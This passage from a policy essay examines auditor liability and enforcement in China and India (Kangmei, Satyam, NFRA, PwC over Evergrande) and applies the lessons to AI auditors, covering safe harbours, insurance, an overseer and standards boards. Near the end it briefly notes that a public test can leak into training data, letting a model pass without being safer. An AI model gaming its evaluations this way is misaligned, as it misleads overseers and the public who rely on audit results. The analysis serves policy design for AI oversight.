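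Investors could sue only after a regulator had imposed a punishment, which limited lawsuits to frauds that the regulator had already found and chosen to pursue. Investors therefore couldn't use the courts to uncover new ones. The rule also made p, the chance of exposure, depend almost entirely on one overstretched agency. Some courts later relaxed the rule. In Zhejiang province, one court threw out an investor's case against an audit firm because no regulator had punished anyone, but a higher court reversed the decision, citing new rules from 2015 on accepting cases. By 2017, investors had won without a prior punishment in four provinces, all with many listed companies.

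The first judgment that really worried auditors came in August 2017, when a Shanghai court held BDO China jointly liable to investors in Shanghai DZH, a listed company it had audited. Shanghai DZH had inflated its 2013 profit by 121 million yuan, nearly three times the profit it reported, so it had made a loss. By January 2018 investors' claims exceeded 380 million yuan, about a tenth of BDO China's annual revenue.

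*Joint and several liability* compares the opinions that auditors issued for 2016 and 2017. It leaves out BDO's clients because BDO may have changed its behaviour to repair its reputation, whereas other firms had only learned that they could lose a lot of money in court. The other firms became less likely to give a clean opinion to companies with large accruals (the gap between profit and cash flow). This change was greater in the four provinces where investors could sue without a prior punishment, and discretionary accruals also shrank more there.

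The difference between provinces makes the finding more convincing, since a nationwide campaign by regulators should have affected auditors everywhere. But two years is a short period, and the four provinces are richer than most, so something else may have changed there. The effect on opinions must also have been small. The study treats the half of companies with above-median accruals as risky, and auditors still gave clean opinions to about 97% of them (48.5% of the whole sample).

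### Kangmei

The largest judgment concerned Kangmei, a producer of Chinese medicine that overstated its cash by a total of 88.6 billion yuan in its reports for 2016 to 2018. According to Mak and Loo (2021), its auditor of almost two decades, GP Certified Public Accountants, had falsified records of its own visits and put in its files bank documents that Kangmei had forged.

Eleven shareholders sued at the end of 2020. The following April, a government-affiliated investor protection body took over and turned the suit into China's first class action under a new securities law. The suit covered everyone who had bought shares between the first false annual report and the first public allegations, unless they opted out, and nobody had to pay court fees in advance.

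On 12 November 2021 a court in Guangzhou awarded 2.46 billion yuan ($385 million) to 52,037 investors, as Caixin Global (2021) reported. That is about 47,000 yuan each, and few people would spend years in court for that on their own. The judges worked out each investor's loss separately and subtracted the part due to the general market. They then divided liability as follows:

| Defendant | Share of the loss | Maximum (million yuan) |
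|---|---|---|
| Kangmei and the organisers of the fraud | 100% | 2,460 |
| The audit firm | 100% | 2,460 |
| The audit partner who signed the accounts | 100% | 2,460 |
| Eight other directors and managers | 20% | 492 |
| Three independent directors | 10% | 246 |
| Two other independent directors | 5% | 123 |

The audit firm had skipped basic procedures, so the court treated it like the people who organised the fraud. According to HKU Business School's analysis of the case, the partner's liability was included in the firm's, so investors couldn't collect twice, and neither side appealed.

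The joint judgment put the auditor at risk of paying 2.46 billion yuan, 43 times the 57 million yuan that the regulator had fined it earlier that year. The auditor could end up paying less, depending on what the other defendants could afford, and that December new investors put 6.5 billion yuan into Kangmei as part of its restructuring.

GP had been the largest audit firm in Guangdong province, but it began losing clients before the judgment. In May 2019, when the regulator began investigating the firm, shareholders of two companies voted to drop it within a week (Caixin Global (2019)). More clients left over the next winter. The reported reasons, in an official list from CICPA, the accountants' institute, include long service by the old auditor and "business development needs", but none mention Kangmei. The firm was losing future income, the R in the inequality, two years before a court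 set any damages. This makes it hard to say how much the damages added to what other auditors already feared.

The class action is also less of a threat than it looks. Only the investor protection body can bring one, and the case must involve an official punishment, serious harm to society and a defendant with the money to pay. Auditors can't know which frauds the body will pick, but can be fairly sure it won't pick many. Ordinary lawsuits may matter more in the long run. Liu and Deng, of the law firm Han Kun, report that in July 2021 China's leadership ordered an end to the rule that an official punishment must come before a lawsuit.

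### Caution and resignations

Independent directors reacted quickly to the Kangmei judgment. The five on Kangmei's board had earned around 10,000 yuan a month, so even the smallest share of the liability came to about a thousand years' pay. Li, Zhang and Shi (2022) found that significantly more independent directors across China resigned in the month after the judgment, particularly at companies with weak internal controls or several recent penalties. Over four months, independent directors also voted against management or abstained more often.

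A director afraid of being sued can reasonably vote against a doubtful deal or leave the company. Voting against the deal protects investors, but leaving protects only the director and can hurt investors, because the company may choose a replacement who has less to lose. Auditors can react in the same two ways.

The evidence on auditors from these years covers the 2020 securities law as a whole, which also raised fines and opened the audit market to more firms. *Litigation Risk and Key Audit Matter Disclosures* (2025) studies how auditors describe, in their reports, the most difficult issues they dealt with. After the law took effect, these descriptions became less alike within each industry and mentioned more company-specific risks. Audit fees and hours both rose. The rise in hours is better evidence of care, because an auditor who expects more lawsuits may charge extra for the risk without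 doing more work.

More specific warnings help investors, though the paper also calls them "disclaimers". An auditor who has described a risk in writing can later argue that investors knew about it. A sensible court would ask whether the auditor also investigated the risk.

The Central University team thinks Chinese courts went too far. It says they often held auditors liable for the whole loss without distinguishing carelessness from deliberate help with a fraud, and relied heavily on the regulator's decisions. It warns that excessive liability will drive people and firms out of auditing. From the 1990s onwards, when claims outgrew auditors' insurance, many countries moved from joint to proportionate liability or set caps. The team would keep joint liability for auditors who collude and limit what careless ones owe. A 2021 draft of China's accountants' law contained such limits, but the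 revision that legislators adopted in 2026 omits them. Its only change to the article on damages is to let the audited company claim too.

### Should partners risk their own money?

Damages deter an auditor only up to what it can lose, so it matters whether a court can take the partners' houses and savings as well as the firm's money. In a traditional partnership, a court can take them even from partners who had nothing to do with the bad audit. In a limited liability company, the owners lose at most what they invested. A limited liability partnership (LLP) protects the personal assets of partners who did nothing wrong, but not those of the partner who was negligent.

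*The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* (Lennox and Li, 2012) gives the example of a firm that has $50 million and loses a $150 million lawsuit. In a traditional partnership, the partners together may have to find the other $100 million. In an LLP, only the negligent partner's personal wealth is at risk. Partners in an LLP therefore have less reason to watch their colleagues or pay for training and quality control, but more reason to do their own audits well, since careful work now protects their personal wealth.

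Britain allowed audit firms to become limited liability partnerships in 2001. Lennox and Li followed 38 firms that switched and 57 that didn't, across nearly 393,000 audits. They found no significant change in modified opinions or in two measures based on accruals. The firms that switched didn't lose market share or have to cut their fees, so clients didn't seem to mind. Those firms also took on more listed companies, which are riskier to audit because more people rely on the accounts.

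Chinese evidence points the other way. Lennox and Li describe a study by Firth and colleagues of Chinese audits from 2000 to 2004. It found that partnerships with unlimited liability were more likely than limited companies to issue modified opinions. Opinion shopping also worked less often at Chinese partnerships, as an earlier section described. However, liability may not explain these differences, because firms choose their own legal form. Cautious accountants may prefer partnerships, or risky clients may avoid them.

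The British and Chinese results are compatible, because a negligent British partner could still lose everything after the switch, while a negligent Chinese partner in a limited company could not. British auditors also had more to fear from courts and regulators in general. How careful auditors are seems to depend a good deal on whether they have something at stake themselves, and much less on whether their colleagues do.

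China's revised law follows this principle fairly well by barring limited liability firms from securities work from January 2027. The Kangmei judgment was 8,200 times the 300,000 yuan minimum capital of such a firm. Partnerships can be either traditional or "special", a form that, under China's partnership law, protects the other partners when one causes a debt deliberately or through gross negligence. The change may have little effect on the biggest firms, since the old licence already required at least 25 partners.

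### India's rules and its courts

India's Companies Act of 2013 also lets a large enough group of shareholders or depositors jointly sue an audit firm and the partners involved for damages over a misleading audit report. But an insurer's index from 1997, which Lennox and Li reproduce, scores the threat of lawsuits against auditors at 2.42 in India, compared with 15 in the United States and 10 in Britain. Although the index predates the Act by sixteen years, a right to sue does little until courts decide cases quickly enough for people to use it.

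Indian lawyers and officials were still debating the auditor's responsibility at the end of 2026. *Auditors As Gatekeepers* (Venugopal, 2026) describes a move from professional negligence towards liability under securities law. Nitin Gupta, who chairs India's audit oversight body, told bankers in October that an audit can't replace a lender's own checks and that several parties share responsibility for good accounts (*Audit can't replace a lender's due diligence*, Business Standard, 2026). A court that agreed might make a careless auditor pay less to a careless bank. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a small shareholder, who has no way to make such checks.

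### Whom would an AI auditor owe?

Courts have been wary of holding accountants liable to everyone who reads their reports. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an auditor for ordinary negligence, because a single mistake could bring claims from any number of strangers. Britain's highest court held in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990) that auditors owe a duty to the shareholders as a group, but not to individuals deciding whether to buy shares. Legislators later had to decide how far to give investors special rights, and nobody has yet decided this for people who rely on AI audits.

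Three groups could bring claims against an AI auditor. The developer can sue under the contract. Investors might sue if the developer's share prospectus quotes the audit with the auditor's consent, since American securities law makes experts liable for statements they allow a company to use in a prospectus. People harmed by the model would find it hardest to win. A hospital that bought a model after reading a clean report could at least show that it relied on the report. The victim of a cyberattack has probably never heard of the auditor, and the attacker chose to attack. American courts have sometimes held safety inspectors liable to strangers who were physically injured, but much of the harm from AI would be financial.

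Contracts can reduce the first kind of claim. Britain has let companies agree to limit their auditors' liability since 2008, and an AI evaluator could ask for the same. But a contract can't take away the rights of people who didn't sign it, so an evaluator might ask the developer to promise to cover any claims by outsiders. That would be bad for the public, because the evaluator would depend on the developer's money if a clean report turned out to be wrong. Since the public rarely sees these contracts, auditors should at least publish their liability terms.

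The present rules could also push AI auditors towards leniency if auditors can be sued for a false alarm but not for a false assurance. A developer that dislikes a harsh report knows who wrote it, has a contract to cite and can afford lawyers. But the people a lenient report endangers may not know each other, or even know that the report exists.

### Can they get insurance?

Lennox and Li cite figures showing that open claims against Britain's six largest accounting firms rose from 3 in 1983 to 627 in 1993, while the average of the three largest claims grew from £39 million to £487 million. Insurers could no longer use past claims to predict future ones, and some stopped covering auditors. AI auditors have hardly any past claims for an insurer to study, and one failure could harm thousands of people at once.

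Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly, and to require the developers they buy from to carry explicit cover for AI risks. This cover would mostly protect developers, but it would also help auditors, because victims who can collect from a developer have less reason to sue the auditor.

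Insurance helps auditors pay damages, but it also gives them less reason to fear a claim. If a policy pays every claim in full, a careless auditor's only loss is a higher premium later. The usual remedy is to make the insured pay the first part of each claim. A fund like the one in the previous section could buy a single policy for all its auditors, with each auditor paying the first $1 million of a claim, and more if it had skipped required steps. Fortune (2024) reports that professional insurance generally excludes regulators' fines, so audit firms pay them from their reserves and may ask partners to contribute.

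China's remedy of putting partners' personal wealth at risk won't work for most of today's AI evaluators. METR, for example, is a nonprofit with no partners, and its staff would be foolish to risk their savings on a judgement that experts can't agree on. Requiring evaluators to carry a minimum amount of insurance would be fairer, as long as insurers offer it.

### Protection for auditors who follow good practice

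Without agreed standards, liability drives away the auditors that could compensate victims and leaves those that couldn't. After a disaster, any test the auditor didn't run will look like an obvious omission, so a court may find even a careful auditor negligent. Suppose a careful auditor makes a profit of $0.2 million on an audit, with a 2% chance of a serious incident and a 50% chance that a court then wrongly finds it negligent. If the auditor has $20 million to lose, its expected loss is 2% × 50% × $20 million, or $0.2 million, which wipes out the profit. If it has only $1 million to lose, its expected loss is $10,000, and the audit is still worth taking.

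Complete immunity would have drawbacks too. An AI auditor has only six large developers to work for, so it has little other business to lose if it gets caught hiding a problem. Without the threat of damages, its honesty would depend on inspection, fines and conscience. Immunity could also leave victims with nobody to sue if the developer argued that it had reasonably trusted a clean report.

As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose "targeted safe harbors", which would legally protect auditing and safety research done in good faith if the auditor complies with established best practices. They add that the protection must avoid a "liability gap". An auditor protected in this way would be in a similar position to a Chinese accountant who can show that they followed the auditing standards. But established practices for AI audits barely exist, so a safe harbour introduced now could protect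 either nobody or anyone who fills in a checklist.

Lawmakers could adopt some liability rules now. They could protect auditors from developers' lawsuits over honest criticism, which would remove an incentive to be lenient. They could also ensure that a clean audit never reduces what a developer owes to people its model harms. And they could make auditors fully liable for false statements about their own work, such as claiming to have run a test they didn't run, because a court can judge those without a theory of AI safety.

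Honest mistakes of judgement are harder to deal with, and a cap on damages would limit how much auditors could lose from them until standards improve. Suppose an auditor owes at most ten times its fee for carelessness, so a $2 million fee means a cap of $20 million. Suppose also that skipping some checks saves $0.3 million, that there is a 5% chance those checks would have prevented a disaster, and that victims would then have a 50% chance of collecting the full $20 million. The expected cost of skipping the checks is $0.5 million, so the auditor should still do them. The cap also lets an insurer estimate the most it will have to pay. Victims of a large disaster would recover only a small part of their losses from the auditor, so the developer would have to remain liable for the rest.

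## What does it take to punish bad auditors?

Courts can make an auditor pay only after somebody sues, but an oversight body can open a case itself and fine the auditor or ban it from auditing. From January 2027, India and China will have similar maximum fines for audit firms, but so far they have used their powers very differently. China punished the mainland arm of PwC, one of the Big Four, within six months of accusing the firm's client of fraud. Some of the cases that India's regulator opened in 2020 went to court and are still unresolved. No public body oversees AI auditors yet, so whoever designs one can still learn from both countries.

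### Accountants judging accountants

For decades, only accountants disciplined India's auditors. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), which Parliament created in 1949, trains accountants, admits them to the profession and investigates their misconduct. SCC Online's *Delhi High Court upholds Section 132 of Companies Act* explains that a case at the institute could begin with a written complaint, and the accuser and the accountant would then each argue their side. This is reasonable when an accountant cheats a client, because the client has a reason to complain. But a client who wanted a lenient audit won't complain about getting one, and investors never see the audit files.

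The system's weaknesses became obvious in January 2009, when the chairman of Satyam, one of India's largest software companies, confessed that its accounts had been false for years. About 50 billion rupees ($1 billion) of its reported cash did not exist. Satyam's auditor, an Indian affiliate of PwC called Price Waterhouse, had let the company handle the letters asking banks to confirm its balances.

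American regulators could act because Satyam's shares also traded in New York, and in 2011 they fined the Indian affiliates $7.5 million. Indian penalties came later and mostly didn't last. In 2015, a court in Hyderabad sentenced two of the firm's partners to seven years in prison, but a higher court suspended the sentences a month later. In January 2018, India's market regulator, SEBI, banned Price Waterhouse firms from auditing listed companies for two years and ordered them to give up about 130 million rupees ($2 million) plus interest.

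An appeals tribunal struck down the ban in September 2019, though it let SEBI recover the money. The tribunal held that SEBI had not proved the auditors took part in the fraud, and that judging the quality of an audit was the institute's job. But at the time of the fraud, the institute could discipline only individual accountants, so under the tribunal's ruling, neither SEBI nor the institute could ban the firm. SEBI appealed to the Supreme Court.

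### A regulator with strong powers

The Companies Act of 2013 provided for a new regulator outside the profession, the National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA). The government didn't set it up until October 2018, nearly ten years after the Satyam confession. The NFRA oversees the auditors of listed companies and large unlisted ones, and it can start an investigation itself or at the government's request. It mostly works from the auditor's own files, so it doesn't need a client to complain.

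The National Financial Reporting Authority's (NFRA) penalties are severe on paper. If NFRA proves misconduct, the Act allows it to fine an individual up to five times the fees received and a firm up to ten times, and to ban either from audit work for six months to ten years (quoted in the Delhi High Court's *Charmi M Shah vs National Financial Reporting Authority*, 2026).

NFRA has used these powers fairly often. It issued 23 disciplinary orders in the year to March 2025, according to TaxGuru, an Indian tax and company law site. The auditors had failed to consider the risk of fraud, gathered too little evidence, or failed to properly examine loans and deals with related companies. A regulator can find most of these failings by reading the audit file, without deciding whether the accounts were right.

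### Prosecutor and judge

Many of the auditors NFRA accused went to court. The most important cases concerned IL&FS, an infrastructure lender that collapsed in 2018, whose auditors included Deloitte's Indian firm. NFRA had reviewed the audits, written reports on their quality, and asked the auditors in formal notices to explain why it should not punish them. The auditors argued that the Act was unconstitutional and that NFRA was acting as both prosecutor and judge.

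On 7 February 2025, the Delhi High Court upheld the Act and the main rules under it. The auditors had objected to being punished for audits they did before NFRA existed. The judges held that an older law already defined professional misconduct, so the Act had changed only who enforced the duty. They also held that an audit firm is responsible for what its partners do on its behalf. They saw no need for a general right to cross-examine witnesses, because NFRA's cases rest on audit files rather than a complainant's testimony.

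But the court still threw out 11 NFRA notices, issued between January 2020 and January 2023, and four final orders, according to CAalley's *Delhi HC quashes NFRA's 11 show-cause notices against CAs, audit firms* (2025). The same people had reviewed the audits, found violations and decided to start disciplinary proceedings. Informist's *HC upholds NFRA power to probe, penalise misconduct by chartered accountants* (2025) quotes the judges as requiring that members "disconnected and disassociated" from the review make that decision.

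Mondaq's *Delhi HC on Vicarious Liability of Auditors* explains that the court allows one body to both investigate and judge, as long as its procedure is fair. NFRA could reuse its old reports if it treated their findings as provisional and let different members consider them afresh. It also had some reason to think its procedure was lawful. An NFRA source quoted in CAalley's *NFRA must separate audit review and disciplinary roles* (2025) said that in December 2023 an appeals tribunal had accepted the way it divided its work.

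Having a separate panel review accusations can prevent many wrong punishments, whereas the original investigators would have little reason to change their minds. Suppose ten out of 100 auditors are bad, and investigators accuse 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the others. They accuse eight bad auditors and between four and five good ones, so over a third of the accused are innocent. If a separate panel then clears 80% of the innocent and 10% of the guilty, only about 11% of those punished are innocent.

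### Punishments on hold

NFRA appealed, and ten days after the ruling the Supreme Court of India issued an interim order in *National Financial Reporting Authority versus Snehal N. Muzoomdar & Anr* (2025). The order allowed NFRA to continue cases in which it had neither prepared a review report nor reached a final decision, but not to issue final orders in them. It also suspended any final orders NFRA had already issued.

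International Accounting Bulletin correctly presented this as permission for NFRA to proceed, but an auditor has less to fear from an investigation that can't end in punishment. The Delhi High Court had already made a similar arrangement for some other auditors in September 2024, when it let NFRA continue with their cases but required the court's permission before any adverse decision took effect.

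A dispute over the audit of Man Industries' accounts for the year to March 2021 shows how long it can take to punish an auditor. In June 2023, NFRA acted against the audit firm and the partners in charge. In December 2024, it sent a notice to another partner, who had reviewed the quality of the audit before the firm signed it. The partner argued that a reviewer is not an "auditor" under NFRA's rules. The High Court halted the case, the Supreme Court sent the question back to NFRA, and NFRA decided in September 2025 that it did have jurisdiction. The partner challenged that decision too. In February 2026, the High Court let the proceedings continue but barred NFRA from issuing a final order until the court's next hearing.

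Other cases have moved no faster. In April 2026, the Delhi High Court put off four more petitions involving NFRA until August (*CA Vinay Aggarwal vs Union of India*, 2026). The Supreme Court does not appear to have given a final ruling as of early December 2026.

Delay weakens a penalty even if the auditor eventually pays it. If a fine L has a chance s of surviving the appeals and arrives after t years, and money loses value at a rate r a year, its value as a deterrent is about

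s × L / (1 + r)ᵗ

A $10 million fine with a 50% chance of surviving six years of appeals is worth only about $3.2 million today, at 8% a year. A regulator could make up for this by tripling the fine, but bigger fines give auditors more reason to appeal.

Besides NFRA, the Indian government's fraud office, the SFIO, also pursues auditors. In August 2026, an appeals tribunal dismissed appeals by the audit firm BSR & Associates and a former partner in a case linked to IL&FS. The New Indian Express' *NCLAT upholds SFIO's power to seek disgorgement of assets in IL&FS-linked case* (2026) reports that the tribunal upheld the office's power to seek the surrender of assets. The government had ordered the SFIO's investigation in September 2018, so it took almost eight years to settle what the office could ask for.

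### The bill and the accountants' requests

The government introduced a bill in March 2026 that would make NFRA a separate legal body with its own fund. PRS Legislative Research's *The Corporate Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* adds that NFRA could make regulations on how it investigates, and could issue advisories, censures and warnings. These milder penalties would be useful because a regulator that can only impose heavy fines and long bans may ignore small failings. A warning also gives an auditor less reason to spend years in court.

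A parliamentary committee reported on the bill in August. It backed a stronger NFRA but recommended dropping prison sentences for people who disobey its orders, according to The Pioneer's *Parliamentary panel suggests recommendations on corporate laws amendment bill* (2026). Instead, it wanted the government to collect unpaid penalties through a new procedure. That change seems sensible if the procedure works, since NFRA's main difficulty has been enforcing its orders.

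The institute has asked for changes that would give accountants more influence over their regulator. The New Indian Express' *ICAI seeks three practising CAs on NFRA governing body* (2026) lists its requests:

- At least three of the 15 members of NFRA's governing body should be independent practising accountants.
- NFRA should use its powers only with the governing body's approval.
- It should remain an authority under the ministry, and the government should keep the power to make rules.
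- It should have five years to open an investigation.
- Auditors should have a clear right of appeal.

Three practising auditors on a governing body of 15 couldn't outvote the others, and they would know how audits work in practice. The request is more worrying combined with the second one. If the governing body had to approve individual punishments, practising auditors would help decide whether to punish their competitors and, some day, their own firms. They could advise on standards and stay out of disciplinary cases.

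A time limit on investigations is fair in principle, because files disappear and people forget, but large frauds often stay hidden for years. In September 2024, China punished PwC over an audit of 2018 accounts, a case that would have been close to the five-year limit. The five years could start when the regulator learns of the problem, with a longer final limit to protect auditors from very old cases.

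Institute officials said the government had accepted most of their suggestions, though they didn't say which. The government was expected to bring a revised bill to the parliamentary session of November and December 2026. Until the bill becomes law and the Supreme Court rules, NFRA can investigate auditors but can't be sure its punishments will take effect.

### How China punished PwC

The Chinese state acts against auditors directly. The property developer Evergrande was one of China's largest companies before it collapsed, and PwC had audited it for almost 14 years. In March 2024, the securities regulator (CSRC) accused Evergrande of a $78 billion fraud during 2019 and 2020. That September, the authorities banned PwC Zhong Tian, PwC's main firm in mainland China, for six months from signing key documents such as audit reports. They also imposed penalties of 441 million yuan ($62 million),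 a record according to Caixin's *PwC China Hit With Record $62 Million Penalty for Evergrande Auditing Scandal* (2024).

*China hits PwC with six month ban and large fine* (Zhu and Xie, 2024) reports that investigators found 88% of PwC's records of its visits to Evergrande's building projects in 2019 and 2020 to be untrue. Some homes that the auditors considered ready for their buyers were still vacant land when the CSRC later inspected the sites. PwC also excluded from its samples any properties that Evergrande marked as "off limits". The CSRC said PwC had, to some extent, covered up and even condoned the fraud.

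The CSRC imposed 325 million yuan of the penalties. The Ministry of Finance added 116 million yuan for the 2018 audit and closed the Guangzhou branch that had led the work. PwC publicly accepted that the audits fell below its standards. The head of its China business, who had signed several Evergrande documents, stepped down after two months in the post but stayed on as chief accountant of the mainland firm.

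Zhu and Xie counted more than 50 Chinese companies that dropped PwC or cancelled plans to hire it in the months after the investigation began, without waiting for the verdict. In the United States, by contrast, earlier evidence showed that audit firms lose no significant market share after a bad inspection report. The Chinese companies may have been responding to government pressure rather than valuing honest audits. In 2023, the authorities had told state-owned and listed companies to be "extremely cautious" about hiring an auditor punished in the previous three years. The suspension also stopped PwC from taking on new state-owned or listed clients for three years.

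The state therefore punished PwC twice, first with a fine and then by steering customers away. In the reporting inequality, the fine is part of L and the lost customers are part of R. A government that influences many customers can raise both. Few other governments could do this to an accounting firm, but any government could do it to an AI auditor by refusing to buy models the auditor had approved.

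PwC's punishment was also unusual for China. The CSRC's share of it was close to the total it had imposed on more than 50 auditors over the previous three years, an average of no more than about 6.5 million yuan each. In 2023, Deloitte's Beijing branch was fined 211.9 million yuan and suspended for three months over its audit of the asset manager Huarong. The average penalty was far smaller, so other firms may reasonably have concluded that they would face a large fine only after a spectacular collapse.

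The punishment came late for anyone who had lent Evergrande money. China acted quickly after making the accusation, but the false site visits dated from 2019 and 2020. A backcheck at the time would only have required someone to go and look at the land.

### Higher fines from 2027

Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reports that China's revised law on accountants doubles the highest fine for improper audit reports from five to ten times the illegal gains. This brings the multiple level with the one in India's Act:

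| | India, under the 2013 Act | China, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fine for a firm | Ten times the fees | Ten times the illegal gains, or 5 million yuan if the gains are below 500,000 yuan |
| Highest fine for an individual | Five times the fees | 2 million yuan for those directly responsible |
| Bans | Six months to ten years | Suspension for one to 12 months, or loss of licence |

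Accountants convicted of a crime over a false report will also be barred from practising for life. Companies that collude with an auditor or push it to issue a false report can be fined up to 5 million yuan, and the responsible managers up to 2 million.

It is easy to work out what the higher multiple could do. Consider an auditor who earns G from a false report, and who must give it back and pay a fine of m × G if caught. Ignoring reputation, the false report doesn't pay if

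p > 1 / (m + 1)

To deter false reports, the chance of punishment has to be at least 17% if the fine is five times the gains, or 9% if it is ten times. But these are maximum fines. If the authorities usually charge twice the gains, the chance has to be at least 33%. It also has to be higher when a false report protects years of future fees that the authorities don't count as gains.

### Do punished auditors do better work?

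A regulator that fines an auditor usually hopes to improve later audits, but improvement is hard to measure. Regulators tend to fine firms after an unusually bad year, which is often followed by a more normal one. If a firm does 20% of its audits badly, inspectors who look at 20 audits will find four bad ones on average, and occasionally eight. A regulator that fines the firm after finding eight will probably find about four the next year, even if the firm has changed nothing.

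A fair test compares punished firms with similar firms that had equally bad results but escaped punishment. It should also examine the auditors' work as well as their reports, because frightened auditors may add warnings to the reports of healthy companies, which would look like greater honesty in a count of modified opinions. DeFond and Lennox found that American auditors issued more adverse opinions after critical inspections, which is encouraging, but this finding concerns criticism more than punishment.

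Punishing one firm could have a larger effect on the other firms, because there are more of them. The best Chinese evidence is still the slight increase in other firms' caution after the BDO China judgment. PwC's clients left before any penalty, as Hubei LiHua's did in 2000, and audit partners at other firms would almost certainly have noticed.

A punishment can also send clients to worse auditors. The 50 companies that left PwC may have moved to equally careful firms, but any that wanted a more lenient audit had a respectable excuse to look for one. A regulator that bans a large firm should track where its clients go and inspect the first audits by their new auditors.

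### Fast or fair?

China's method is appealing after the IL&FS cases, but PwC's case was unusually clear because an inspector could visit the site and see that the land was vacant. A regulator is much more likely to be wrong about whether an auditor should have doubted a forecast, and a ban can destroy a firm before it has a chance to clear its name. India's courts let auditors challenge the regulator, but as a result some possibly guilty ones went unpunished for years.

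Much of India's delay was avoidable. NFRA could have had separate people reviewing audits and judging auditors from the start, which would have required a few extra members. Parliament could have defined more clearly whether reviewers count as auditors. The law could also set deadlines for appeals and let an independent panel decide within weeks whether a ban should apply during the appeal. The panel could then quickly stop an auditor accused of inventing evidence, but let one accused of poor judgement keep working until the appeal ended.

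Choosing who controls the regulator is harder. Accountants understand the work but may go easy on colleagues. A government is less likely to be lenient out of professional sympathy, but it may own the audited companies, as China's does, or want them to succeed. It can also spare a favoured audit firm and punish an unpopular one, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has. Courts limit this risk only if they are willing to rule against the government, as the Delhi High Court was.

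I think the better arrangement is a public regulator that has its own income, keeps practising auditors off disciplinary cases, and publishes its reasons for each decision, including decisions not to punish. Published reasons let outsiders compare similar cases. They would have been useful after Satyam, when several authorities took ten years to establish which of them could punish the auditor.

### An auditor of AI auditors

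Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit like the PCAOB, the American overseer of financial auditors, to act as an "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation or hold the auditor accountable in other ways. The government would have the final say over its standards to give the body legitimacy, but the body should be able to change as fast as the private sector. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of the quality of AI audits, and to make the results public. Those studies need no new law and could start with the first audits under the White House accord, which has no penalties.

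The body would need several powers, which don't all have to come from the same place:

| Power | Purpose | Who could grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Read audit files and rerun tests on the model | To find careless or invented work | Developers and auditors by contract, or a legislature |
| Publish findings with the auditor's name | To warn customers, insurers and the public | The same, preferably with legal protection against lawsuits |
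| Withdraw accreditation | To remove bad auditors from the market | The accrediting body, though it matters only if buyers or the law require accreditation |
| Demand documents, impose fines and ban auditors | To deal with people who refuse to cooperate | Only a legislature |

The first two powers are worth having even without the others. The six companies in the accord could write them into their audit contracts now, but a developer could remove them when its contract came up for renewal. Illinois could make them permanent for the audits its law requires from 2028 by accepting reports only from auditors who agree to inspection. The largest developers would then have to hire such an auditor for their Illinois audits, and would have little reason to hire a different one elsewhere.

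Congress could create a national body, as it created the PCAOB in 2002 after Enron's collapse. Opponents would probably challenge it in court, as Indian auditors challenged NFRA. In 2010, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had made it too hard to remove the PCAOB's members, but the Court let the body continue. In 2024, the Court ruled that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties. An AI overseer that relied mainly on withdrawing accreditation might face fewer objections than one that imposed large fines.

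### Who would write the rules?

An overseer also needs rules to enforce. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that fixed standards for AI audits can do harm. Different organisations write inconsistent standards, and nobody is responsible for withdrawing outdated ones. A standard written for ChatGPT when it was released in 2022 would have been inadequate a year later, after OpenAI had changed the model and added images. The paper calls for a permanent board that keeps revising both the standards and the auditing methods.

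They give two more reasons to avoid fixed tests. When a rule sets a maximum level of risk, companies have a reason to stay just under it, because reducing risk further costs money. And once a test is public, it can end up in the data used to train the next model, which may then pass without being any safer. A board could replace tests regularly and keep some of them secret.

Constantly revising the standards makes punishment harder, however, because it would be unfair to punish an auditor in 2028 for ignoring a method that the board adopted after the audit. The board should therefore date each version of its standards, and the overseer should judge an audit by the version in force at the time. The Delhi High Court let NFRA punish auditors for older audits because the law already defined misconduct. AI auditing has no such definition, so a future overseer may be unable to punish auditors for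 the audits they are doing now.

Manheim and colleagues suggest several duties that don't depend on the latest testing methods and could be adopted immediately. Auditors should report a serious failure even if the developer fixes it before release, because the fix doesn't show that the rest of the system is sound. If a developer lies to its auditor, the auditor should report the lie, not just correct the false statement. Confidentiality agreements should be public, so that readers know what the auditor was not allowed to tell them. An overseer could check that auditors met all these duties by comparing the audit file with the published report.

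Manheim and colleagues also distinguish between a bad result and a bad audit. An audit can be excellent even if it finds that a model is dangerous, just as an accountant can correctly report that a company is bankrupt. The overseer should therefore punish auditors for what they hid, invented or failed to check, and leave lawmakers to decide how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

The board and the overseer should be separate, or at least have different people in charge. Developers and auditors have to help write the standards because they know the technology, and Manheim and colleagues want the public and people harmed by AI to help too. But none of these groups should decide whether an auditor keeps its accreditation. The field has so few experts that nearly everyone qualified to investigate an AI auditor will have worked with it or competed against it. The people who make the final decision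 don't all need to be AI experts, though. A retired judge or an air accident investigator can decide whether an auditor ran the tests it reported.

An overseer would hesitate to suspend an AI auditor because there are so few of them, whereas PwC's Chinese clients could turn to dozens of other firms. The overseer could instead ban the individuals responsible and put an outsider in charge of the firm's remaining audits. It could also require every auditor to keep its files in a form that another team could take over.

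## Can a new profession borrow credibility from abroad?

An overseer for AI auditors would take years to build. Companies in emerging markets could win investors' trust more quickly by hiring an auditor with a famous international name or by selling shares in New York, where American inspectors were supposed to check their auditors' work. Inspection seems to have improved audits, including some the inspectors had no authority over, but a famous name guaranteed much less where the law was weak. China kept the inspectors out until 2022, when its companies risked being removed from American exchanges. Accounting firms are now bringing their names and standards to AI, and governments test some models, but most of them examine only what a developer agrees to show them.

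### What a famous name covers

A company in Mumbai or Shanghai that hires one of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) is hiring a local firm. KPMG (2026) describes itself as a global organisation of independent member firms in 138 countries and territories. Each firm is legally separate, and the English company KPMG International doesn't serve clients. Investors who lose money over a bad audit therefore usually have to sue the local firm, even if they trusted it because of its namesakes' work in London or New York.

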